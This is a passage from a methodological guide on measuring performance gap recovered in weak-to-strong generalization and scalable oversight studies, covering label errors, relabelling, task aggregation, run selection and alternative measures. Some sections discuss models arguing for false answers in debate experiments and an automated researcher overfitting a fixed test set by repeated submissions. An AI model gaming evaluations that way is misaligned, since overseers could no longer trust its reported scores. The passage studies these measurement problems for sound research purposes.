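| Student | 60 | 20 | 40 | x_S = −20 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 80 | 20 | x_C = 60 |

PGR is (60 − 20) / (60 + 60), or 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.51.

If ten of the 40 labels that count against the student are wrong, correcting them raises x_S to 0 and PGR to 60 / 120, or 0.50. If ten of the 80 labels that favour the ceiling are wrong, correcting them lowers x_C to 40 and raises PGR to 40 / 100, or 0.40. But correcting ten wrong labels among the 90 that count against the weak supervisor lowers PGR to 20 / 100, or 0.20.

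### Relabelling step by step

1. Sort the items into the three disagreement groups, using only the systems' predictions.
2. Draw a random sample from each group. An item in the student's group has the most influence on the ratio. An item in the weak supervisor's group has 1 − PGR times as much, and one in the ceiling's group has PGR times as much. If labels are wrong equally often in all three groups, the best sample sizes are therefore in the ratio 80 : 60 : 33 here (group size times influence).
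3. Hide the key, the predictions and the groups, shuffle the items, and add some on which all three systems agree, so that the experts can't assume every item is contested. Two experts label each item independently, and a third settles any differences.
4. In each group, count the wrong labels in each direction. Correcting one changes the net count by two. Multiply the total change by the group's size over the sample's size, and add it to the original net count.
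5. Recompute PGR and its interval.

Suppose the experts relabel half of each group, 140 items in all:

| System that differs | Items relabelled | Wrong labels that matched it | Wrong labels that matched the other two | Change after scaling up | New net count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60 of 120 | 1 | 3 | −8 | 52 |
| Student | 30 of 60 | 1 | 4 | +12 | −8 |
| Ceiling | 50 of 100 | 3 | 1 | −8 | 52 |

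The corrected PGR is 44 / 104, or 0.42.

Relabelling only a sample adds some uncertainty. If the experts relabel m of the M items in a group and find k wrong labels, and j is the number wrong in one direction minus the number wrong in the other, the net count gains a variance of about

4 × M² × (k/m − (j/m)²) × (1 − m/M) / m

In this example, the figures are 31, 38 and 31. Each is divided by the square of the test size before it goes into Fieller's formula. The weak supervisor's figure is added to v_N, v_D and v_ND, the student's to v_N, and the ceiling's to v_D. The 95% interval is then 0.15 to 0.67. If the experts had relabelled all 280 items and found errors at the same rates, it would be 0.20 to 0.63. A larger test set would narrow the interval more than relabelling the other 140 items.

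The experts can make mistakes too. Random mistakes cancel if they are equally common in the three groups, just as random errors in the key do. The original annotators are a poor choice, though, because they may repeat their earlier errors.

### Items on which all three systems agree

Correcting the label of an item on which all three systems agree can change their accuracies but can't change a two-class PGR, because all three systems gain or lose credit together. Suppose the labels match the systems on 650 of the 720 agreed items, so that W, S and C are 74%, 78% and 86%. If 30 of those 650 labels are wrong and the labels on the other 70 agreed items are right, the true scores are 71%, 75% and 83%, and PGR is still 4 / 12.

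A study should therefore also relabel a sample of the agreed items if it reports accuracies, sets the ceiling at 100%, or uses balanced accuracy. With the ceiling at 100%, correcting these labels lowers the ratio from 4 / 26 to 4 / 29. Corrections also change how many items count as positive, which affects balanced accuracy.

The US FDA's statistical guidance on medical tests appears to advise the opposite, telling researchers who compare a new test with an imperfect standard to recheck some of the cases where the two agree. But that advice concerns sensitivity and specificity, which, like accuracy, depend on every case. It also concerns agreement between a test and the standard. The disagreement groups depend on whether the systems agree with one another, so each group contains labels for and against the student.

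### How many labels are wrong in real datasets

Published error rates depend heavily on how researchers looked for errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that supplied one of the two tasks in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching study. More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault, but the estimate for the whole exam is 6.49% after adjusting for the subjects' different sizes. Step 4 above makes the same kind of adjustment.

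In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item in the eight smaller sets, and each item in a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest. They confirmed 51% of the flags on average, which implies an average error rate of at least 3.3%.

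In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong reference answers to produce what they call platinum benchmarks.

| Dataset | Items with any fault | Items with a clearly wrong label | Source |
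|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 6.5% | No overall figure | Gema and colleagues |
| MMLU, virology | 57 of 100 | 30 to 33 of 100 | Gema and colleagues |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.9% | 0.7% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon product reviews | 3.9% | 1.6% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 27 of 300 | 1 of 300 | Vendrow and colleagues |
| SVAMP mathematics problems | 30 of 300 | 3 of 300 | Vendrow and colleagues |
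| TabFact, claims about tables | 30 of 200 | 3 of 200 | Vendrow and colleagues |

(Vendrow and colleagues' text gives 5% for GSM8K, but their own counts come to 9%.)

Most of the faulty items don't simply have the wrong label. Vendrow and colleagues checked 3,062 questions across 14 text benchmarks and found that 310 were badly written and only 26 had a wrong answer in the key. On IMDB, the workers failed to support the original label for 725 reviews, but a majority chose the opposite label for only 173. Even experts disagree about what counts as a fault. Three of Gema and colleagues' annotators judged whether the same questions were faulty, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

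The counts from Northcutt and colleagues and from Vendrow and colleagues are lower bounds, because nobody checked the items their searches did not flag. This matters less for PGR if the models used in Vendrow and colleagues' method include the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling. Whenever two of these systems give different answers, at least one contradicts the key, so the method flags the item. It misses only wrong labels that all three systems match, which don't affect the ratio.

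Neither group found much reason to expect random errors. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that most of the errors they confirmed are systematic, and that larger image classifiers matched wrong labels more often than smaller ones. In a weak-to-strong study, the same tendency would inflate the ceiling. Gema and colleagues found that on professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suspect that the models had memorised the questions, in which case the models may also have memorised the mistakes in the answer key.

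### Errors among the items a strong model misses

Errors can be far more common among the items that a strong model gets wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix faults in real software. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved these 138 problems in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct program didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem never mentioned.

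The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems in the audit, which didn't cover the other 362 in the benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500. A test that rejects correct programs makes a problem look hard, so selecting problems by failure picks out such tests. This selection misses tests that accept incomplete programs, because those problems look solved.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Human engineers judged 249 of them broken, while a review by AI agents with a final human judgment found 200 broken. The engineers identified tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

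Coding problems need a different rule for deciding which items to relabel. A faulty test can reject all three systems' programs even when the ceiling's program is correct and the other two are wrong. The systems then appear to agree, but a fair test would widen the gap. Researchers should therefore also check a sample of the problems on which all three programs passed or all three failed.

### Preference data

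Wen and colleagues took the training items and one of the two test sets for their chat task from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people judge pairs of chatbot replies. The published quality figures for these datasets measure agreement between annotators, which is hard to convert into an error rate.

Weighted kappa measures agreement between annotators, penalising large disagreements more than small ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers made further checks and kept only the three annotators who agreed most out of up to five. Discarding dissenting annotators raises kappa even if the remaining labels are no more accurate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports values above 0.8 for each of its subsets and 0.878 for the preference version of HelpSteer2.

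Agreement looks much lower with the dissenters included. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 using all the annotations. Annotators preferred different replies in 24% of pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. In a sample of these disagreements, length played a part in 44%, formatting in 32%, and factual errors and similar failures in the replies in only 24%.

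### How relabelling goes wrong

The most tempting shortcut is to recheck only the items where the strong model disagrees with the key. Suppose that in the example one label in ten is wrong on each side of each group. Correcting all of them shrinks every net count by a fifth and leaves PGR at 0.33. Here is what happens if researchers check only the labels that contradict one of the systems:

| Labels that researchers check | Net counts afterwards (x_W, x_S, x_C) | PGR |
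|---|---|---|
| All 280 | 48, −16, 48 | 0.33 |
| Those that contradict the student | 66, −12, 44 | 0.49 |
| Those that contradict the ceiling | 66, −24, 64 | 0.32 |
| Those that contradict the weak supervisor | 42, −24, 44 | 0.21 |

Each partial check can only raise the score of the system it starts from, because it leaves out labels that wrongly gave that system credit. Starting from the ceiling barely distorts the ratio here, but only because the gain and the gap are both about a third too large.

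Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepant resolution. The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from it, even with a perfect second test. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it. Researchers who have already taken the shortcut can correct the resulting bias by relabelling a random sample of the remaining disagreements and weighting each item by one over its chance of selection. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes a similar remedy for hospital data, where a model's alerts can influence which patients get tested.

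Letting the strong model advise the experts causes a similar bias. Suppose ten labels in the student's group are right and count against the student, but the experts read the student's reasoning and change them. PGR rises to 0.50, just as it would if the ten labels had been wrong. The student and the ceiling start as the same model, so advice from either could favour both over the weak supervisor. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers formed their own judgment before they saw the automated analysis, which protects against the influence of such advice. They did see the reference solution, which a blind relabelling would hide.

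Experts can also change labels that were never wrong. If some people prefer a different reply because they like short answers, an expert who sides with the minority is expressing a preference, not correcting an error. Experts therefore need a way to mark items that have no single right answer. Suppose 12 of the 60 items in the student's group are of this kind, and their labels match the student on four and the other two systems on eight. Reversing all 12 labels raises PGR from 0.33 to 0.40, and leaving the items out gives 0.37. PGR would range from 0.27 if all 12 counted against the student to 0.47 if all 12 counted for it.

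The FDA warns that discarding ambiguous results is likely to bias an estimate, and suggests calculating the estimate twice, once with each reading of the ambiguous results. For PGR, this means reporting the range of 0.27 to 0.47 alongside the score calculated without the ambiguous items.

### Counting the labels that would overturn a result

Sometimes relabelling is impossible, perhaps because a paper reports only three scores. A reader can still work out how many wrong labels would overturn its conclusion. If the conclusion depends on whether PGR is above or below some value r, the smallest number of corrections that would bring PGR to r in a two-class test with n items is

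n × |N − r × D| / 2

The formula assumes that r is between 0 and 1 and that all of the wrong labels are in the student's group and err in the same direction. For the example, where the gain is 4 points and the gap 12 points, it gives:

| Conclusion | r | Fewest wrong labels that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The student beats its supervisor | 0 | 20 |
| The student recovers less than half of the gap | 0.5 | 10 |
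| The student falls short of the ceiling | 1 | 40 |

Statistical significance is easier to overturn. Seven wrong labels would be enough for the 95% interval to include a PGR of 0.

If the errors are in the other groups, more corrections are usually needed. Each correction in the weak supervisor's group has 1 − r times the effect of one in the student's group, and each correction in the ceiling's group has r times the effect. Bringing PGR to 0.50 would take 20 corrections in either of these groups alone, or a mixture such as six in the student's group and four in each of the others. With more than two classes, the formula still gives the minimum number of corrections, but the actual number could be up to twice as large because correcting a label may change a net count by only one.

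Ten labels are only 1% of the test, well within the error rates researchers have found, but they are a quarter of the 40 labels that count against the student. Errors in the opposite direction would also offset them. The count is a worst case, so a large number is more informative than a small one. In this example, at least 40 of the 120 labels that count against the student or favour the ceiling would have to be wrong for the student to match the ceiling.

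Northcutt and colleagues made a less pessimistic calculation of this kind for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They increased the share of test images whose original labels had been wrong, and measured when the ranking of two classifiers changed. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share rose by 6%. This approach keeps the pattern of real errors, but it requires labels that someone has already corrected.

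A reader who has the item-level results and a plausible limit on the error rate can use the same reasoning to calculate a range for PGR. If at most 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, there are up to six errors in the weak supervisor's group, three in the student's and five in the ceiling's. PGR could then be anywhere from 22 / 118, or 0.19, if all the errors are in the least favourable direction, to 58 / 122, or 0.48, if they are all in the most favourable. Even with errors at that rate, the student couldn't have recovered half of the gap. This range accounts only for label errors and doesn't include the additional uncertainty from the finite test.

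## Combining tasks, choosing among runs and reporting

Most weak-to-strong studies cover several tasks, and the way they combine them can change the headline PGR more than label errors do. Take three invented tasks, the last of which has almost no gap:

| Task | W | S | C | Gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 60% | 70% | 80% | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Science questions | 70% | 76% | 85% | 6 | 15 | 0.40 |
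| Grammar | 90% | 92% | 91% | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |

### Mean, median or totals

A researcher can average the three ratios, take their median, or divide the total gain by the total gap. Here is what each gives, and what happens if the student loses 2 points on grammar instead of gaining 2:

| Summary | Grammar gain of 2 | Grammar gain of −2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 0.97 | −0.37 | What share of the gap does a student recover on average, if every task counts equally? |
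| Median of ratios | 0.50 | 0.40 | What share does it recover on a typical task? |
| Total gain / total gap | 0.50 | 0.39 | What share of all the missing accuracy points does it recover? |

The mean depends almost entirely on the task with the least information. A one-point error in the grammar student's score changes the mean by 0.33 and the total by 0.03, but does not change the median.

Dividing the totals gives the same result as averaging W, S and C across tasks and dividing once. The result is an average of the PGRs weighted by their gaps, so a single task with a very wide gap can dominate it. An interval is easy to compute because the variances and covariances in Fieller's formula add across tasks that have separate test items. If each gap has a standard error of 1.2 points, the total gap of 36 points has a standard error of about 2.1 points, which puts it far from zero. The interval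 applies only to these three tasks. Generalizing to other tasks also requires accounting for the choice of tasks, for example by resampling whole tasks.

Random label errors don't shift the ratios for two-class tasks, so the mean and median of those ratios don't shift either. But the errors give badly labelled tasks less weight in the total, just as they give badly labelled groups of items less weight within one test. If 20% of the science labels are wrong, that task's gain and gap shrink to 3.6 and 9 points, and the total rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

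Burns and colleagues report the median over their 22 language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, a training term that rewards confidence raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. A few extreme ratios have little effect on the median, but it hides the datasets on which the term did little or did harm.

They also plot median accuracies, but a reader can't calculate the median PGR from those. In the example, the median accuracies are 70%, 76% and 85%, which give a PGR of 0.40, while the median of the three PGRs is 0.50. In their comparison of stopping points, the error bars around the medians are standard errors of the mean, which measure uncertainty in the mean and grow with every extreme ratio.

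The choice of summary can also decide whether a method appears to work. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. A similar confidence term did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets. A one-sided test of the mean effect gave p = 0.135, and a signed-rank test, which EleutherAI reads as a test of the median, gave 0.079. A sign test, which uses only the number of wins, would give about 0.013. The p-values differ because the five losses were mostly among the larger differences. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a benefit was weak, which seems right, since a method that usually helps a little and sometimes hurts a lot is not clearly an improvement.

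PGR can also be averaged across weak models when several of them supervise one student. Cui and colleagues calculate a PGR against each weak model and report the mean. Suppose the student scores 85%, the ceiling is 90% and the weak models score 60%, 70% and 80%. The PGRs are 0.83, 0.75 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.69, while averaging the weak scores first gives a PGR of 0.75. The student recovered only half of the gap above its best supervisor, which neither average shows, so the individual weak scores belong in the report too.

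### Dropping tasks with small gaps

Researchers can avoid the most extreme ratios by leaving out tasks whose gap is too small. EleutherAI started with 25 datasets and excluded four on which all three models scored above 0.999. The gap on those four was at most 0.001, so excluding them lost nothing measurable.

Their score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. If the errors depend only on the class, they multiply AUC differences by 1 − α − β, as they do balanced accuracy differences, so PGR stays the same. Such errors also limit the expected AUC of even a perfect model to 1 − (α + β) / 2. Scores above 0.999 therefore mean that either the four datasets have almost no errors of this kind or all three models learned the same errors. Scores that high are also surprising for a model with half a billion parameters, and something in the data may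 reveal the labels.

Less extreme filters change what the average describes. *SkillAudit* (2026), which measures how much added "skills" help an AI agent, reports a mean gain score of 0.183 over 643 scenarios for an agent running on GPT-5.4. The mean was 0.648 over the 93 scenarios that the agent passed less than half of the time without a skill. Almost 60% of the 643 scenarios started with a pass rate above 0.8, which left little room for improvement. Both averages are correct, but they describe different sets of scenarios. Similarly, a PGR computed from wide-gap tasks doesn't measure how students do where supervisor and ceiling are close.

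Filtering on the measured gap also introduces a bias, because some tasks pass only when their gaps look wider than they are by chance. If the ceiling's score was too high by chance, PGR comes out too low. If the weak supervisor's score was too low by chance, any PGR below 1 comes out too high.

Suppose many tasks have a true gap of 3 points, 1,000 test items each and disagreement groups of 8%, 4% and 7%, as in the earlier 3-point example. A researcher keeps those with a measured gap of at least 4 points. About a fifth of them pass, with an average measured gap of 4.7 points. Total gain over total gap for the tasks that pass is then:

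| True PGR | PGR after filtering |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 |

The filter moves every ratio towards g_W / (g_W + g_C), which is 0.53 here. It therefore understates good methods, overstates poor ones, and reduces the difference between them from 0.60 to 0.38.

Researchers can fix this by splitting each task's items at random, deciding from one half whether the task passes, and computing the scores from the other half. The gaps in the second half are right on average, because the luck that helped a task pass in the first half doesn't affect the second. To avoid wasting items, researchers can then swap the halves and pool the two results. Items that share a question should stay in the same half.

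Splitting the test set removes only the luck in the test items. A ceiling run that happened to train well will score well on both halves, so removing that luck requires a new training run. A ceiling model that has learned the annotators' mistakes will also score well on both halves, and fixing this requires corrected labels.

However researchers choose their tasks, they should list the ones they dropped and give W and C for each. They should also disclose any points they leave out of a plot. EleutherAI cut some extremely low PGRs off the graph of its probe experiments and said so in a note under the results. Without the note, readers would assume the graph showed the full range.

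### The best of many runs

Suppose a researcher trains 100 equally good students and reports the one with the best test score. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the best score is about 2.5 points too high on average. With a gap of 5 points, that adds 0.50 to PGR, so a student that truly recovers half the gap seems to match the ceiling.

| Runs tried | Excess in the best score | Excess in PGR, 5-point gap | Excess in PGR, 20-point gap |
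|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 points | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 0.65 | 0.16 |

These figures assume that the runs' errors are independent. But students evaluated on the same test set share part of their error, and only the part they don't share affects how they rank. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large.

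Taking the best of 100 ceiling runs as well only partly fixes the problem. Both S and C then rise by 2.5 points, so a true PGR of 0.50 becomes 5 / 7.5, or 0.67.

Some of the difference between runs may be real, because one random seed can produce a better model than another. Choosing the better model is reasonable for someone who wants to use it. But a PGR that describes a training method should be averaged over runs, since the next person to use the method will get a new seed.

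The safest procedure is to choose the run on one set of items and score it once on another. EleutherAI divided each dataset into four parts: one for training the supervisor, one for training the student, one with the supervisor's labels for deciding when to stop training, and one for the final test. Comparing many methods on the final test would still favour the luckiest method. EleutherAI reduces that problem by also reporting the methods that failed.

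Repeated selection on a fixed test set also rewards students for matching its wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong in a pattern that a student can learn. A student that starts to match half of these wrong labels gains 2.5 points on the test but loses 2.5 points of true accuracy. With a gap of 5 points, its PGR rises by 0.50. A search over many runs will tend to select such students, and so will an automated researcher that can submit answers repeatedly. New test items labeled by the same annotators remove gains due to chance but not gains from matching the annotators' errors, so the final test needs labels that experts have checked independently.

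### Alternatives to the ratio

Several other measures avoid dividing by the gap. The table compares them on a two-class test where W, S and C are 70%, 80% and 90%. The outperforming ratio also uses a fourth model, with an assumed accuracy of 75%. The agent score difference uses a judge, who is assumed to give the true answer a probability of 0.8 when a model argues for it, and the false answer a probability of 0.6 when a model argues for that instead.

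| Measure | True value | With 10% random label errors | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | 0.50 | 0.50 | The size of the gap |
| Three accuracies | 70%, 80%, 90% | 66%, 74%, 82% | A single figure to compare |
| Gain, S − W | 10 points | 8 points | How much improvement was possible |
| Remaining distance, C − S | 10 points | 8 points | How weak the supervisor was |
| Outperforming ratio | 1.25 | 1.15 | The distance to the ceiling |
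| Agent score difference | 0.40 | 0.32 | Any baseline or ceiling |

The three accuracies are the most informative, because a reader can compute the next two rows and PGR from them. Guo and Yang report accuracy and PGR side by side. Their ceilings on GSM8K are only 7.4% to 12.6%, so a reader can see that any positive gap there is narrow.

The gain, S − W, is the better choice when the ceiling is doubtful, because it is unaffected by errors in the ceiling model's training labels or by label errors that the ceiling model copies. Its interval is also always finite. But a gain of 2 points could be most of the possible improvement or very little of it.

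The remaining distance is the accuracy lost by training on weak labels instead of reference labels. It may matter more than the share recovered to someone deciding whether weak supervision is good enough, but it depends heavily on the ceiling. In the earlier example where the ceiling had learned the annotators' mistakes, the measured distance was 13 points and the true distance was 5.

Absolute and relative measures can give very different impressions of the same data. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) tests a training policy meant to compensate for a model's weaker subject domains. Among 240 pairs of domains, the difference in accuracy never shrank by 5 points, but a ratio measure of the gap shrank by at least 10% in 30 pairs. Both counts are lower than expected by chance, since assigning the same gains to the domains at random would have met the 10% threshold in about 78 pairs and the 5-point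 threshold in about 14. Any threshold for "closing a gap" needs a comparison with chance, whichever measure it uses.

#### The outperforming ratio

*Discrepancies are Virtue* proposes the outperforming ratio alongside PGR, and it doesn't require a ceiling run. A researcher fine-tunes the strong model directly on the small labelled set that trained the weak supervisor, then divides this model's error by the student's error. A ratio above 1 means the student had the lower error, so using the weak supervisor helped. If the ratio is below 1, training the strong model directly on those labels would have given better results and taken less work.

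We can't settle that question with PGR. In one set of simulations in the paper, the supervisor and the student relied on largely the same features. The student beat its supervisor, so its PGR was positive, but it did worse than the strong model trained directly on the small labelled set. Burns and colleagues found a related problem in chess, where students of very weak supervisors sometimes scored below the same model without fine-tuning.

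The paper defines error as the distance from the true function, so it doesn't account for errors in the test labels. Random label errors add to both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The effect is largest for accurate models. If the true accuracies are 95% for direct training and 98% for the student, the ratio is 5 / 2, or 2.5. With 10% random label errors in a two-class test, it falls to 14 / 11.6, or about 1.2. The errors don't change which side of 1 the expected score falls on, so the measure can still show whether the student is more accurate than direct training.

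#### The agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for debate and similar methods. Its counterexample is a judge who believes whatever a model chooses to say. On a sample of mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be right equally often without overseeing anything. In a sandwiching study, the same judge would get a high S and a high PGR.

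Their alternative is to run each question twice, with a model arguing for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. If p_T and p_F are the probabilities that the judge gives to the answer the model argued for, then

agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F

A positive value means the model does better by telling the truth. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. The logarithm can be infinite, so in practice they use Brier scores, which are based on squared errors. The difference then simplifies to 2 × (p_T − p_F), which is 0.40 in the example.

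They tested it on 100 GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and a single one-sided argument 1.23. When the judge could question a one-sided adviser, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, which suggests that the conversation made this judge easier to mislead. Because the test used one judge and so few questions, the large difference between debate and the adviser the judge could question is more convincing than the small one between debate and the judge alone.

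If the key swaps the two answers, the item's score changes sign, so random swaps at rate e multiply the average by 1 − 2e and leave the order of the methods unchanged. In this experiment, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the false answers, so if the key was wrong, the alternative was probably wrong too, and comparing two false answers doesn't measure honesty.

The measure also has no counterpart in ordinary weak-to-strong training, where nobody argues for an answer. It requires models that argue convincingly for false answers when told to, and an experimenter who knows which answer is true.

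#### Why keep PGR

PGR is the only measure in the table that puts tasks of different difficulty on a common scale. Guessing gives 50% on Burns and colleagues' yes/no language tasks and close to 0% on their chess puzzles, so a 5-point gain means different things on the two. Using PGR, they could report that ordinary training recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when GPT-4 learned from a model at GPT-2's level, and usually only about a tenth in reward modelling. PGR is also the only measure in the table whose expected value doesn't change when labels have random errors. Both advantages depend on a sound ceiling and a wide enough gap, so PGR works best when reported alongside the accuracies.

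### What to report

The example entries below describe the invented test with 280 contested items from the discussion of relabelling.

| Report | Example | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracies | W 74%, S 78%, C 86% | Recalculating PGR and interpreting values outside 0 to 1 |
| Item count | 1,000 two-class items, no two from the same question | Judging the sampling error |
| Disagreement table | Groups of 120, 60 and 100 items, with net counts of 60, −20 and 60 | Computing an interval and the number of wrong labels that would overturn the result |
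| Seeds | Three full repeats, with W, S and C for each (the other entries are for the first) | Seeing how much the scores vary between training runs |
| Ceiling training | Same items, settings and stopping rule as the student, but with reference labels | Judging whether C is too low |
| Estimated label error | Experts relabelled 140 contested items blind and found 13 wrong labels; corrected PGR 0.42 | Seeing how far label errors moved the ratio |
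| Interval | Fieller 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.51 before correction and 0.15 to 0.67 after | Knowing which values the data exclude |
| Number of runs tried | 12 students, with the final one chosen on separate items | Allowing for selection |

A study of several tasks should give these entries for each task, including any dropped tasks, and state which summary statistic it used to combine the tasks.

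## Applying the checks to published results

Most PGRs are published without some of these entries, so readers have to work out what they can conclude from the ones available. Two results from Burns and colleagues are good first examples because one is very high and the other very low.

### A high score on language tasks

The high one is the median PGR of nearly 0.80 that Burns and colleagues reached on their language tasks, up from about 0.25, by rewarding the student's confidence. Instead of the weak label alone, the student's target becomes

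target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The weak label is a probability, and the student's own answer is its current prediction converted to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. After that, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and the student's answer is "no", the target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.18. Training on this target teaches the student to keep answering "no".

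Wrong test labels can't explain most of this increase. The two students have the same W and C on each task, so only S differs, and a label error rate of e can distort the difference between their scores by at most 2e. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed an average error rate of 3.3% in their ten test sets, which would allow a distortion of up to 6.6 points. On a task with a gap of 25 points, going from 0.25 to 0.80 requires a difference of almost 14 points. Wrong labels could produce nearly half of that only if the confident student matched every wrong label and the ordinary student matched none.

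In a few of the most successful settings, the confident students also agreed more with the reference labels, which they had never seen, than with the weak labels they had trained on, so they were not simply copying their supervisor.

There are still two reasons to think that 0.80 is too high. One is that the method uses a little information from the reference labels. It converts the student's predictions to yes-or-no answers using a cut-off that makes half of each batch "yes". That share is right only because the researchers had used the reference labels to balance the classes. They report that setting the cut-off this way made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few. Someone who had only weak labels would need to estimate the share from them.

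The other reason is that large models have probably read material resembling the test questions. If they picked up a mistake that is also in the answer key, the student and the ceiling share it, and PGR comes out too high. Burns and colleagues tested whether the gains depend on earlier reading by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise image models that had never seen a class label. PGR was still roughly 0.40 to 0.60 with ordinary training. So strong students can beat weak supervisors without help from earlier reading, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.80 came from that help.

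The large improvement remains after these checks, at least when very weak supervisors train strong students on these models and tasks. It may not extend to other models, given the weak evidence from EleutherAI's replication.

### A low score on reward modelling

On the preference data behind ChatGPT, ordinary training usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues say the confidence method doesn't work on this data either.

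The accuracy axis in Burns and colleagues' plot runs from 60% to 72%, so the gap is at most about 12 points. If the gap is 10 points, a PGR of 0.10 is a gain of one point, for example if W is 62%, S is 63% and C is 72%.

Random errors in the test labels don't lower the expected PGR, so the fact that people disagree a lot about which of two replies is better doesn't by itself explain the low score. A ceiling score of 72% could come from a perfect model and labels with 28% random errors, or from a mediocre model and perfect labels, and the PGR is 0.10 either way.

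Errors in the ceiling model's training labels don't help explain the result, because they would lower C and raise PGR. The effect is probably small anyway. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected replies in part of the training data and found reward models fairly robust to the swaps. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making 25% of the training labels random apparently lowered a reward model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, from 0.843 to 0.804. If clean training labels raised C by 4 points here and didn't change the other scores, PGR would be 1 / 14, or 0.07.

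That leaves the possibility that the ceiling model learned the annotators' habits and got credit for them on the test. Suppose the supervisor and the student match wrong test labels equally often and the ceiling model matches them more often. The next table shows how much more often it would have to do so for the true PGR to be higher than 0.10:

| True PGR | True gap | Extra wrong labels matched by the ceiling, as a share of the test |
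|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 points | 0% |
| 0.20 | 5 points | 2.5% |
| 0.50 | 2 points | 4.0% |
| 1.00 | 1 point | 4.5% |

These shares are small compared with the rates at which annotators disagree, but they count only mistakes that the ceiling model learned and the supervisor didn't. Both models trained on labels from the same annotators, and a small model can learn to prefer long replies, for example, as easily as a large one. A true PGR of 0.50 would also mean that the true gap between the supervisor and the much larger model is only 2 points in judging replies. Mistakes learned from annotators could plausibly hide a true PGR of 0.15 or 0.20, but probably not one of 0.50.

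The annotators' habit of preferring long replies may not be an error. If the reward model is meant to predict what these annotators prefer, that habit is part of the right answer, and the ceiling model should get credit for predicting it. The ratio needs correcting only if the reward model is meant to identify the reply that is better by some other standard. The dataset is private, so outsiders can't relabel it by any standard.

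One experiment suggests that low PGR has a cause other than the labels. Burns and colleagues doubled or tripled PGR by first training the student to generate the replies, without changing the preference labels. When they also stopped training at the best test score, PGR reached about 30% to 40%. They think the extra training helps because a model that has only learned to predict text may not readily represent which reply is better, and the experiment fits that explanation well.

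A one-point gain is also hard to measure. If the supervisor and the student disagree on 15% of the comparisons, it takes about 5,800 comparisons to put that gain 1.96 standard errors from zero. (On a two-class task, the disagreement rate is one minus the student-supervisor agreement, which Burns and colleagues plot.) An individual PGR of 0.10 may therefore be indistinguishable from 0. But Burns and colleagues found low scores for nearly every pair of models they tried, which is stronger evidence than any single pair, even though the pairs share a test set. This supports the conclusion that students recovered little of the gap, although whether they recovered 5% or 15% remains uncertain.

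### Chess, where an engine checks the labels

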